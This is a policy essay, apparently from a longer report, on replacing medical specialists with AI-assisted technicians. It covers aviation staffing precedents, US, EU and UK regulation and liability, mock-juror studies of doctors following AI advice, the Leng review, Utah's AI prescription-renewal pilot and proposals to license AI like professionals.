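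Aviation researchers first worked out what the second pilot does, then looked for something that could do it equally well. One of the second pilot's jobs is noticing when a colleague is no longer fit to fly. In an old simulator experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation, so the researchers made this the standard for any monitoring system. They found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Before removing a specialist, hospitals could likewise record how often the specialist notices something that others missed, and how quickly.

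A second problem was how long the sleeping pilot would take to become useful. Earlier research suggests that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The study's own simulator tests showed no such effect on crew performance, but the participating pilots doubted that anyone would wait out a fixed recovery period in an emergency. The same concern applies to a doctor woken at 3 a.m. to rescue a patient. A drill that times only the doctor's arrival would not test whether the doctor can think clearly by then.

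The third problem was the loss of cross-checking. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake was discovered only after the other pilot returned to the cockpit. The manufacturers said new systems would help but gave the researchers too little detail to judge how well, so the researchers did not assume the systems would work.

EASA now plans to have airlines introduce new cockpit technology with both pilots on duty, and to consider smaller crews only if experience shows that the technology improves safety. Hospitals could likewise keep the specialist in the room and record how often the specialist is needed.

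But the aviation standard only partly suits medicine. If regulators keep the second pilot, airlines pay another salary and passengers still fly. According to the study, removing that pilot was unlikely to save much money anyway, because the limits on working hours would stay the same. Demanding proof of equal safety therefore does the public very little harm. When patients are waiting for a procedure that could save their lives, the same demand can lead to deaths, as the on-site rule did in the invented example.

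US aviation provides a warning about the opposite approach, which is to relax a requirement before there is evidence that doing so is safe. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting exemptions that let a single pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two, partly because no data specifically showed that safety would suffer and partly to collect such data. In September 2026 it announced that it would end the exemptions. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes widespread violations of the conditions, including incomplete and falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders of one type, 13 had lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.

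The FAA also reported that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. That is a serious warning, but it doesn't show whether a second pilot helps, because neither group had one. The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use could explain some of the difference. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Citation Jet Pilots and the National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, questioned the decision and asked for the data. FAA head Bryan Bedford later admitted that the decision looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). He has also said that extra training and changes to the aircraft could reopen the question, according to *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot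 Path* (Ryan, 2026).

The violations were harder to catch because the FAA granted many of the exemptions to training companies, which tested pilots and then had no further contact with them. If a company lost its exemption, the pilots it had approved might never find out and could go on flying alone. A hospital that sends technicians on a sedation course could make the same mistake if it files their certificates and never tests them again.

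## Which bodies can require a specialist, and who is liable without one?

A hospital cannot decide alone what its technicians may do, even if it tests them every year. Regulators, lawmakers, insurers and courts each control part of that decision, and a clinic that wants to work without a specialist has to satisfy all of them. Few of their rules name a specialist. Most require someone "trained", "competent" or "qualified" and leave the hospital to decide who that is, often after considering who would be sued if something went wrong.

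| Body | What it controls | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | Which users a product is for, and what training the maker must offer | Give anyone the right to practise |
| Legislature or licensing board | Scope of practice: which occupations may do which tasks | Make an insurer pay or a hospital agree |
| Payer | Supervision as a condition of payment | Forbid a service that someone else pays for |
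| Hospital or accreditor | Credentialing: which named people may do a task there | Permit what the law forbids |
| Professional society | Standards that hospitals and courts may adopt | Compel anyone to follow them |
| Court | Who pays compensation after an injury | Set staffing for everyone in advance |

### The United States

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device and for what use. Under section 520(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can also restrict a device to people with specific training, or to certain facilities, if the device can't be used safely without that restriction. The FDA restricted Sedasys in this way. But under the same section, the FDA cannot exclude people solely because they lack certification from a specialty board. So it can require a skill, such as managing an airway, but not membership of a specialty.

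The FDA has asked for much less with AI-guided ultrasound. It has written its 2020 decision on Caption Guidance, including the labelling requirements, into a permanent regulation for all products of that kind (FDA, 2025). Makers must also develop a training programme and show in usability tests that it works. Under these rules the FDA cleared a rival program, UltraSight AI Guidance, in 2023. This program is for medical professionals "not including expert sonographers", according to the clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces. Its intended users are therefore the less expert ones, though its label must carry the same warning as Caption Guidance about who may interpret the images.

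These duties fall on the company. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally sold device on their own patient, so the agency can do little about a clinic that lets a nurse use the probe without taking the course.

Each state decides whether the nurse may take the scan at all. Legislatures define each licensed occupation's scope of practice, and boards of nursing and medicine interpret it and discipline people who exceed it. Nursing laws rarely mention particular machines, so a clinic may have to ask the board or rely on a doctor's power to delegate. A few states, including Oregon and New Mexico, license sonographers, which raises the question of whether a nurse guided by software is doing a sonographer's job. The FDA's phrase "medical professionals" doesn't settle this, because a device label doesn't license anyone to perform scans.

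Medicare has the most detailed rules on where a supervisor must be. They cover diagnostic tests that it pays for under its physician fee schedule. The government's online code of regulations (eCFR) defines three levels of supervision in *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*.

| Medicare's term | Where the supervisor must be | Nearest level of presence |
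|---|---|---|
| General supervision | Anywhere, while keeping overall direction and control | Reachable remotely, or absent |
| Direct supervision | In the office suite and immediately available, or present by live video | On site, or reachable remotely |
| Personal supervision | In the room | In the room |

Every test under this rule needs at least general supervision, and some need more. If a clinic doesn't provide the required level, Medicare treats the test as not "reasonable and necessary" and won't pay. The clinic could still scan a patient who paid in cash, but few clinics can build a service for older people on cash payments. Medicare's regional contractors and private insurers can add their own conditions, such as a certified sonographer or an accredited laboratory.

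The rule calls for a physician to supervise, but not necessarily a specialist in the field, such as a cardiologist for a heart scan or a radiologist for an X-ray. Since 2021, nurse practitioners, clinical nurse specialists, physician assistants, nurse anaesthetists and nurse-midwives have also been able to supervise where state law allows, according to *Supervision Requirements for Diagnostic Tests* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A registered nurse performing a test needs a supervisor under this rule, but a nurse practitioner whom the state authorises to perform the same test with the same software does not. Other rules on working with a doctor may still apply to the nurse practitioner.

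Supervision by video began as an emergency measure during the COVID-19 pandemic and became permanent on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests*. A telephone call isn't enough because the supervisor must be able to see as well as hear. Video supervision isn't allowed for operations whose fee includes 10 or 90 days of aftercare (a "global surgery indicator" of 010 or 090), according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*.

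That is an odd place to draw the line, because the length of aftercare is a poor guide to how fast a patient can deteriorate. Some CT scans need an injection of contrast dye, which occasionally causes a severe allergic reaction. A doctor on video can recognise the reaction, but someone in the clinic has to give the adrenaline. "Direct supervision" used to require someone in the building who could help, but it may now require only someone online who could advise. A clinic that meets Medicare's condition must therefore still arrange separately for emergency treatment on site.

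Medicare also lets more skilled operators work with less physician supervision. Some tests normally require a physician in the room, but direct supervision is enough when a certified radiologist assistant performs them, if state law allows it. Direct supervision can now take place by video, so the physician may not need to be in the building either.

### The European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation lets each member state decide which health professionals may use a device. Under the regulation, the manufacturer specifies what the device is for and any special training or qualifications its users need. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a certification company called a notified body checks the evidence before the device gets its CE mark.

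The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that these rules apply wherever the maker is based.

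Neither article names a profession. Lawmakers were more specific about remote facial recognition, where the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for medical scans, so a hospital could satisfy Article 26 with a nurse if it could show that the nurse was competent to oversee the particular AI system.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start date by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A model that is lawfully on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for software that its makers update often.

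The 2026 regulation also requires the European Commission to identify, by August 2027, duties that it can relax where other product law protects people at least as well. These can include the maker's design duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people, which should therefore remain. A separate duty to promote "AI literacy" adds little, because the regulation softened it. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

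National professional law is often the real obstacle. German doctors may delegate many tasks to trained assistants, but not tasks that require a doctor's own knowledge and skill. Even if a CE-marked program can guide a nurse to a usable image, someone still has to decide whether a heart scan may be delegated. The answer may differ between countries even when the software, the certificate and the patient's illness are the same.

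### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Britain. Like the FDA, it has power mainly over what the maker sells and claims. The General Medical Council registers doctors, the Nursing and Midwifery Council registers nurses, and the Health and Care Professions Council registers radiographers.

British law protects some professional titles but reserves few tasks for particular professions. A nurse who takes heart scans breaks no general licensing rule, although the nursing council's code requires nurses to work within their competence. "Sonographer" isn't a protected title. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and clinics, which must have enough suitably qualified and competent staff. It can restrict services that don't meet this requirement, but the requirement doesn't specify when a specialist must be present.

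The rules are much tighter for X-rays, CT and other procedures that use ionising radiation. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in September 2024, describes four roles:

- The employer writes the procedures and decides who may fill the other roles.
- The referrer, a registered health professional, asks for the exposure and supplies the medical details.
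- The practitioner, also a registered health professional, justifies the exposure by judging that its benefit outweighs the harm.
- The operator carries out a practical part of the work, such as taking the image or evaluating it.

One person can fill several of these roles. None of the definitions requires a radiologist. An employer can authorise people by profession, by grade or by name, and can limit someone to simple work such as X-rays of the arms and legs. Practitioners and operators must have adequate training, and the employer must keep training records for inspectors.

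The regulations do require a human. The guidance allows software to support the evaluation of an image but not to work autonomously, and the NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* adds that only trained human operators can be responsible for that evaluation. A suitably trained radiographer can therefore report a chest X-ray alone in Britain, but AI can't. The guidance isn't binding, and only a court could rule definitively on what the regulations mean. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* notes that the latest amendments took effect in England, Scotland and Wales in October 2024, when Northern Ireland had yet to amend its separate regulations.

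None of this applies to ultrasound, because it uses no ionising radiation. Missing heart failure on an ultrasound can do as much harm as missing cancer on an X-ray, but the law requires human evaluation only for the X-ray.

### One nurse's scan in three systems

Suppose a registered nurse in a small clinic uses guidance software to scan the heart of a breathless patient. The clinic has no cardiologist on site, so the nurse sends the images to one a hundred miles away, who reads them the next day. The table uses Germany as the example for the European Union because the answer depends on national law.

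| Where the scan could stop | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the software | FDA has cleared products for such users | CE mark must cover use by nurses | MHRA must accept the product's certification |
| The nurse's right to scan | State law and the nursing board | National limits on what doctors may delegate | No general bar, but the nurse must be competent |
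| Payment | Medicare wants a proper order and at least general supervision | Doctors need approval to bill public insurance for ultrasound | The NHS body that funds the service decides |
| Local permission | Clinic's own credentialing | Clinic's own rules | Clinic's own rules, open to inspection |
| Reading the images | Label reserves it for qualified professionals | Usually a doctor | Employer's policy; radiation rules don't apply |

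In the United States, the most likely obstacles to nurses performing heart scans are a nursing board that considers the scans outside a nurse's scope and a clinic that refuses to credential the nurse, rather than the software. The patient's own doctor, or a nurse practitioner where state law allows, must order the scan, so Medicare would not pay for scans offered to passers-by from a van. If the scan needs only general supervision, the supervisor can be in another town.

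Even with a certified program, the German nurse could fail at the second step if the authorities regard the scan as a doctor's task. Payment is another obstacle, because doctors, not machines, hold the approval to bill. A French hospital would face a similar question under French law.

The British nurse faces the fewest formal barriers, so nearly everything depends on the employer. If the patient also needed a chest X-ray, a practitioner would have to justify it and a trained human would have to evaluate it.

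In the American and British versions, no rule requires a cardiologist to be on site. Replacing the cardiologist's reading with software would be harder. In the United States, it would contradict the warning on the guidance software's label, and the reading program would need its own authorisation for use without a clinician. In Britain, the employer would have to defend the decision to use software instead. Radiation law would not leave that decision to the employer if the image were an X-ray.

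### Who pays when the scan is wrong?

Suppose the scan misses a failing heart, the clinic sends the patient home, and the patient dies. The family might sue the nurse for scanning badly, the supervising doctor for training the nurse badly, the cardiologist for accepting poor images, the clinic for the whole arrangement, or the manufacturer for misleading guidance.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that to win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient or family generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused the injury. The standard of care was traditionally whatever doctors customarily did. According to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*,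 some American jurisdictions now use what a reasonable physician would have done instead. This standard allows for local conditions such as the staff and equipment available, so a remote clinic should find it easier to defend working without a cardiologist than a city hospital that had one available.

American juries hear experts hired by each side, while German judges usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, if the person who gave the treatment was not qualified to give it, the court presumes that the lack of qualification caused the injury. The clinic then has to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that a cardiologist would also have missed the failing heart.

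English courts won't usually find a professional negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts, as long as the practice is logical. Inexperience is no excuse. In *Wilsher v Essex*, a 1980s case, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which gave misleading oxygen readings. The Court of Appeal judged the junior by the standard of the post, not by the junior's own experience. It found the senior doctor negligent for missing the mistake, but not the junior, who had asked the senior to check the work. By the same reasoning, a court would probably hold a nurse who takes on a sonographer's task to the standard of that task, and the nurse would be much safer legally after asking for help.

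Supervisors also face legal risk. Under Medicare's general supervision, the physician remains responsible for training the staff who perform the test and for maintaining the equipment. This responsibility is a condition of payment and doesn't itself create a right to sue, but a family's lawyer could use it as evidence of what the supervisor should have done. Doctors may reasonably hesitate to supervise ten nurses in ten towns.

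Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence. They can also be negligent themselves, for instance by giving the probe to someone they never trained. If a hospital uses a device on patients or with staff the maker did not intend, the hospital takes on blame that might otherwise fall on the maker.

In the United States, a manufacturer's liability depends partly on how its device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest approval route protects manufacturers from many claims under state law. Sedasys was approved through that route, while UltraSight took an easier one that gives much less protection. Patients injured by the most closely examined devices may therefore have to seek compensation from the hospital or its doctors, which gives hospitals another reason to want an expert nearby.

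The European Union is about to make claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects in updates under its control.

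Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A company that sells guidance software for nurses could hardly defend a confusing display by arguing that a cardiologist would have understood it. This gives makers a reason to test their products on less skilled users, but also a reason to label them "for specialists only". If many used that label, the directive could keep specialists involved even though it contains no rule about staffing.

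The directive covers products, not medical services. Ordinary negligence law would still apply to a nurse who ignores a correct instruction or a cardiologist who misreads a good image.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but both sides consider what a jury would do when they negotiate. Researchers have tried to find out how juries would decide by giving hypothetical cases to members of the public.

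In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, and a higher score meant less risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with the American public, the German public and German doctors, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint.

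| People judging | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For a given dose, every group gave a higher average rating to the doctor whose choice the AI had supported, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. These results suggest that rejecting such advice does not clearly protect them.

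The size of the effect is less certain. With the dose held constant, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points to American participants' ratings in 2020 but only 0.42 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. The drop is evidence against that prediction, but not strong evidence, because the two studies recruited through different companies and both excluded many people for failing attention or comprehension checks.

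In one study, people judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a brain bleed if AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, in which more than 1,300 people judged this and other cases. Just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

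When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is perfect until someone tells them otherwise.

The order in which the radiologist reads the scan and sees the AI's result also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Of 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The lower figure is close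 to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when no AI was used, though the participants and the exact question were different. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's result may therefore also protect the radiologist in court.

These findings suggest that a specialist's check on AI is less independent than it seems. A hospital may keep a radiologist to catch the AI's mistakes, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage that radiologist from overruling it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns radiologists that if they wrongly disagree with AI, it will be "used against you". It is then safer for the radiologist to agree and order another test, and patients bear the worry and expense of false alarms.

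All the defendants in these experiments were doctors. No mock jurors judged a nurse who had followed AI with no specialist nearby, or a hospital that had chosen to work that way. Jurors who treat AI as nearly infallible might forgive the nurse, or they might ask why there was no doctor. The written cases also left out the opposing expert witnesses, lawyers and deliberation of a real trial.

### How fear of liability can keep the specialist in the room

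Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of being held liable depends on the chance that a patient is harmed and the chance of then losing the case. A specialist can reduce the first by rescuing patients, and may reduce the second because the hospital can show that it provided the most qualified person available.

Neither part includes people who never got the procedure, because a hospital seldom has to compensate someone it never accepted as a patient. In the previous section's invented example, the on-site rule led to more deaths overall than technicians working alone, but only 0.8 of those deaths followed a failed rescue, compared with 7.5 under technicians. An administrator who considered only lawsuits would therefore keep the specialist, although more people would die.

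A hospital may save only a modest amount in legal claims by keeping a specialist on site. If each death after a failed rescue cost the hospital $1 million, claims would average $10 per treated patient with a specialist on site and $75 with technicians alone, a saving of $65. An American anaesthesia provider cost $600 to $2,000 per case when Sedasys was on sale, so a hospital that paid this fee itself would not keep the provider just to avoid claims. At $10 million per death, the saving would be $650 and the decision would be much closer. But where an insurer paid the provider separately, the hospital got the legal protection without paying the fee, so even a saving of $65 would be a reason to keep the provider.

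Individual doctors have stronger reasons for caution than these averages suggest. Even if insurance pays the damages, a lawsuit can take months of a doctor's time and harm their reputation. A gastroenterologist choosing between an anaesthetist and a machine may choose the anaesthetist just to share the responsibility. A malpractice insurer can add to the pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when no specialist is on site.

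The custom of having a specialist present can sustain itself. If every hospital keeps a specialist in the room, expert witnesses can truthfully testify that this is normal practice, and the first hospital to stop has to defend departing from it. A professional society's statement can have a similar effect. The American Society of Anesthesiologists can't order a clinic to do anything, but a family's lawyer can ask why the clinic ignored its advice on propofol. The first hospital to stop has a somewhat easier defense under English law, where a practice can be defensible even if most of the profession does something else.

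It is unclear how often this fear decides staffing. For Sedasys, the only direct evidence is one nurse anaesthetist's suspicion. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to AI in precision medicine, but the doctors they discuss were deciding whether to take advice, not whether to be off site during a procedure.

Explicit permission from a licensing board would reduce the fear of liability but not remove it. Courts generally treat compliance with such a rule as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. A clinic could follow every rule on who may use the probe and still lose a case because a careful clinic would have called a cardiologist for that patient.

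## By what process should a society decide?

Fear of lawsuits makes hospitals think about the patients they might injure, but very little about patients who never reach them. A society that wants to consider both groups has to decide on staffing deliberately, and almost everyone qualified to help stands to gain or lose from the decision.

### Who wants what

Specialists know the most about what can go wrong, but they also lose income when someone cheaper replaces them. Their strongest argument is that much of their work goes unrecorded. If a supervising doctor corrects a technician's mistake in time, the case looks uneventful in the records, as if the technician had managed alone. Doctors told the Leng review, an English inquiry described below, that supervisors regularly caught potential incidents this way.

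The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has been sceptical of specialists' claims about safety. In a 2014 policy paper on advanced practice nurses, its staff argued that requiring a physician's supervision can reduce competition, raise costs and limit access to care. They wanted legislators to restrict nurses only if there was evidence of a safety problem, and no more than that problem required. A year later the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, after complaints that were mostly about low prices and seldom about harm. The court held that a board controlled by people who practise the trade it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

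The FTC's reasoning applies better to nurses with long training and decades of practice than to technicians with a new machine, who have no record to examine. Competition protects people only if they can judge what they are buying, and a sedated patient can't tell whether the person at the bedside knows how to open an airway.

Hospitals, insurers and manufacturers gain from cheaper staffing, and they can fairly argue that specialists could use the time saved on easy cases to see patients who are waiting. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) argues that most clinical AI on sale still only assists clinicians or acts semi-autonomously, and that its full value depends on progress towards autonomy. But the savings may not reach those who have to make the change. With Sedasys, for example, insurers saved a fee while hospitals paid for the disposables.

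Technicians may gain status, pay and more interesting work, but they also risk taking the blame when a machine they cannot correct makes a mistake. Their best argument is that they often know the task and the patient better than a doctor who comes in for two minutes. This is true of some radiation therapists, for example.

Patients' interests differ, because a change that helps people who would otherwise have had no procedure can leave others without their specialist. The first group is much harder to consult, because there may be no hospital record of their names.

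A British consultation shows how opinions can follow interests. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report*, 761 people and organisations answered a call for evidence in the winter of 2025–26. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% against 37%), and the organisations that employ them leaned towards "restrictive" (48% against 38%). The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the country, and they don't show that anyone was insincere. But a government's impression of the problem would depend heavily on which group it mainly heard from.

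### The Leng review: deciding after twenty years

Physician associates assess and treat patients, and anaesthesia associates give anaesthetics. Both work under a doctor's supervision but are not doctors themselves. The NHS introduced these roles in the early 2000s, and many doctors objected as the number of associates grew over the past decade. In autumn 2024 the government asked Gillian Leng, a former head of England's health guidance body, to examine whether the roles were safe and effective. The government had to decide how much of a doctor's work people with much shorter training could do, which is the same kind of decision that AI-assisted procedures require.

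The Department of Health and Social Care's *The Leng review* (2025) drew on many kinds of evidence. Leng's team commissioned a review of published research and invited hospitals to send unpublished audits. The care regulator searched coroners' warnings, whistleblowers' files and incident reports for mentions of associates. Hospitals supplied five years of figures, broken down by profession, on "never events", which are serious mistakes that proper precautions should prevent. The team also surveyed 8,558 frontline staff, held three patient focus groups and three expert panels, and heard from families of patients who had died.

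All this produced little evidence that could settle the argument. The team found no published research on the safety of anaesthesia associates, although they had been in use for some twenty years. The hospital audits were small, mostly from before the pandemic, and did not account for which patients the associates had treated. Physician associates appeared more often than expected in one national source, coroners' warnings, but less often than expected in another, never-event reports. Most studies did little to adjust for how sick the patients were or how closely a doctor was supervising.

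Leng decided anyway, writing that "now is not the time to defer to the wisdom of future research". The review found no convincing reason to abolish either role and no case for leaving them unchanged. Its recommendations included:

- renaming both groups "assistants", with standard clothing and badges to distinguish physician assistants from doctors;
- keeping physician assistants from seeing patients whose problem nobody has yet identified, except under national protocols;
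- keeping anaesthesia associates within an interim scope of practice published by the Royal College of Anaesthetists;
- a continuing national audit of anaesthesia safety, comparing teams with and without associates.

The government accepted all the review's recommendations, and NHS England wrote to hospitals on the day of publication (NHS England's *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025)). The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the review "not sufficient" to protect patients and doctors (Londonwide LMCs' *Leng review of physician associates published*).

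Anaesthetists did better. In *Association response to the Leng Review*, the Association of Anaesthetists says that its "principal ask" was to keep the interim scope unchanged, and that the review recommended this. The association had a representative in the group that wrote the scope. Leng also recommended that any expansion of the role use models that consultants support. Their support matters in practice because they must be willing to supervise, but the recommendation comes close to giving one profession a veto over the growth of another.

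That does not prove the decision was wrong. Far more doctors want to train in anaesthesia than there are places, which gave Leng a separate reason to doubt that the NHS needed more anaesthesia associates. A country with enough willing doctors but too few training posts could fund more posts instead of changing who does the work. An inquiry limited to whether the cheaper worker is safe would miss that option.

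The NHS's most damaging mistake was not recording from the start who treated whom, and with what supervision. With those records, Leng would have had far better evidence for the review. Clinical Services Journal's *Government accepts PA review recommendations* reports that the review's last recommendation is for safety systems to routinely record staff group. A health service introducing AI-assisted technicians could keep such records from the first patient.

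### Utah: permission first

Utah has tried giving permission early and checking as it goes. Its regulatory sandbox, which relaxes particular rules for a company under official supervision, lets a chatbot from Doctronic renew prescriptions. Renewing a prescription is not a procedure, and the patient has already had the drug, but this is still one of the few real attempts to remove the doctor from a medical decision in planned stages.

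Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they took effect. After that, the software could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval, and doctors would check less.

Starting with full review is sensible, but 250 renewals is a small sample. Even if doctors found no dangerous errors in it, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. High agreement between the software and the doctors would also be weak evidence of safety, because most renewals are routine and a program that approved every request would usually agree with the doctor. Requests that a doctor would refuse are more informative, and a pilot could include planted ones.

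*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. One good reason for caution is that a renewal gives a doctor a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient, perhaps because of a new illness or a side effect the patient hasn't linked to the drug. But the board's members also have a stake in the decision because the software could displace their profession, as do the officials running a sandbox, because they want to attract companies.

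The pilot's legal basis is fragile. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, that Utah waived the requirements, and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. A state cannot waive federal law, so the programme depends partly on federal officials continuing not to intervene. In October the software was still handling routine renewals, which Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, describes as a response to a shortage of clinicians. The pilot therefore outlasted the board's objection, but its survival is a political result and provides little evidence of safety.

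A dose from a sedation pump can't wait for a doctor's review the way a prescription can. For a live procedure, each stage would therefore have to let the specialist be farther away, rather than reduce how many decisions the specialist signs off on.

### The British commission

The UK has started by seeking advice on what the rules should be. In September 2025 its medical device regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body of clinicians, regulators and technologists. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people before publishing its recommendations in September 2026 (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

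The best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the commission compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new AI model would enter use early, under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation based on its record. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, stronger enforcement powers, and publicly searchable safety information about each device.

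HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes two further proposals that matter for staffing. Hospitals that have shown they are ready could host early deployments. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should also set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff, such as the technician who might otherwise take the blame, are not left with responsibilities they lack the support to carry out.

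Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA is starting a new phase of its own sandbox, the AI Airlock, to test how to monitor devices after hospitals begin using them. The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and will consult next year on how to classify them. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that did much of the commission's research. She said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to carry this out.

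The commission was asked how to regulate AI, not how to staff procedures, so someone else must still decide who has to be present. The L-plate comparison is useful here because British law requires a learner's companion to be at least 21 and to have held a full licence for three years. That specifies what the supervisor must be able to do, which a general demand for "human oversight" does not. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge programme ai@cam, likewise warns that a human in the loop can become a superficial form of governance.

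### Should an AI hold a licence?

Some people would go further and treat capable AI as a practitioner. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed that oversight of systems that plan and act independently should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals, and that each system should have to perform well on simpler work first (Patient Safety Learning, *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*). Its members also agreed that regulators should prepare now for AI that may match human professionals in many fields (*National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*). In the United States, the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the product.

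The idea is attractive partly because a professional's permitted tasks can widen with experience and shrink after mistakes, whereas a device is approved for a particular use. AI could also gain experience quickly, because every copy of the same version adds to one record, and a thousand copies could handle more cases in a month than a doctor sees in a career.

All copies of a program share the same faults, so a regulator may have to suspend them all at once. If a regulator strikes off one doctor, patients can usually see another, but suspending a program might close hundreds of clinics on the same day. A regulator who knew that could hesitate too long.

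Examinations also work differently for people than for software. A medical examination tests a small part of what a doctor can do, and examiners can assume that someone who passes will also notice a patient turning blue, but they cannot assume this of software. A licence would also have to apply to one version of a program, or the version treating patients might not be the one that passed. The threat of losing a licence encourages doctors to be careful because they have a career and a reputation to lose. Software has neither, so a company or hospital would still have to answer for the result and pay for any harm.

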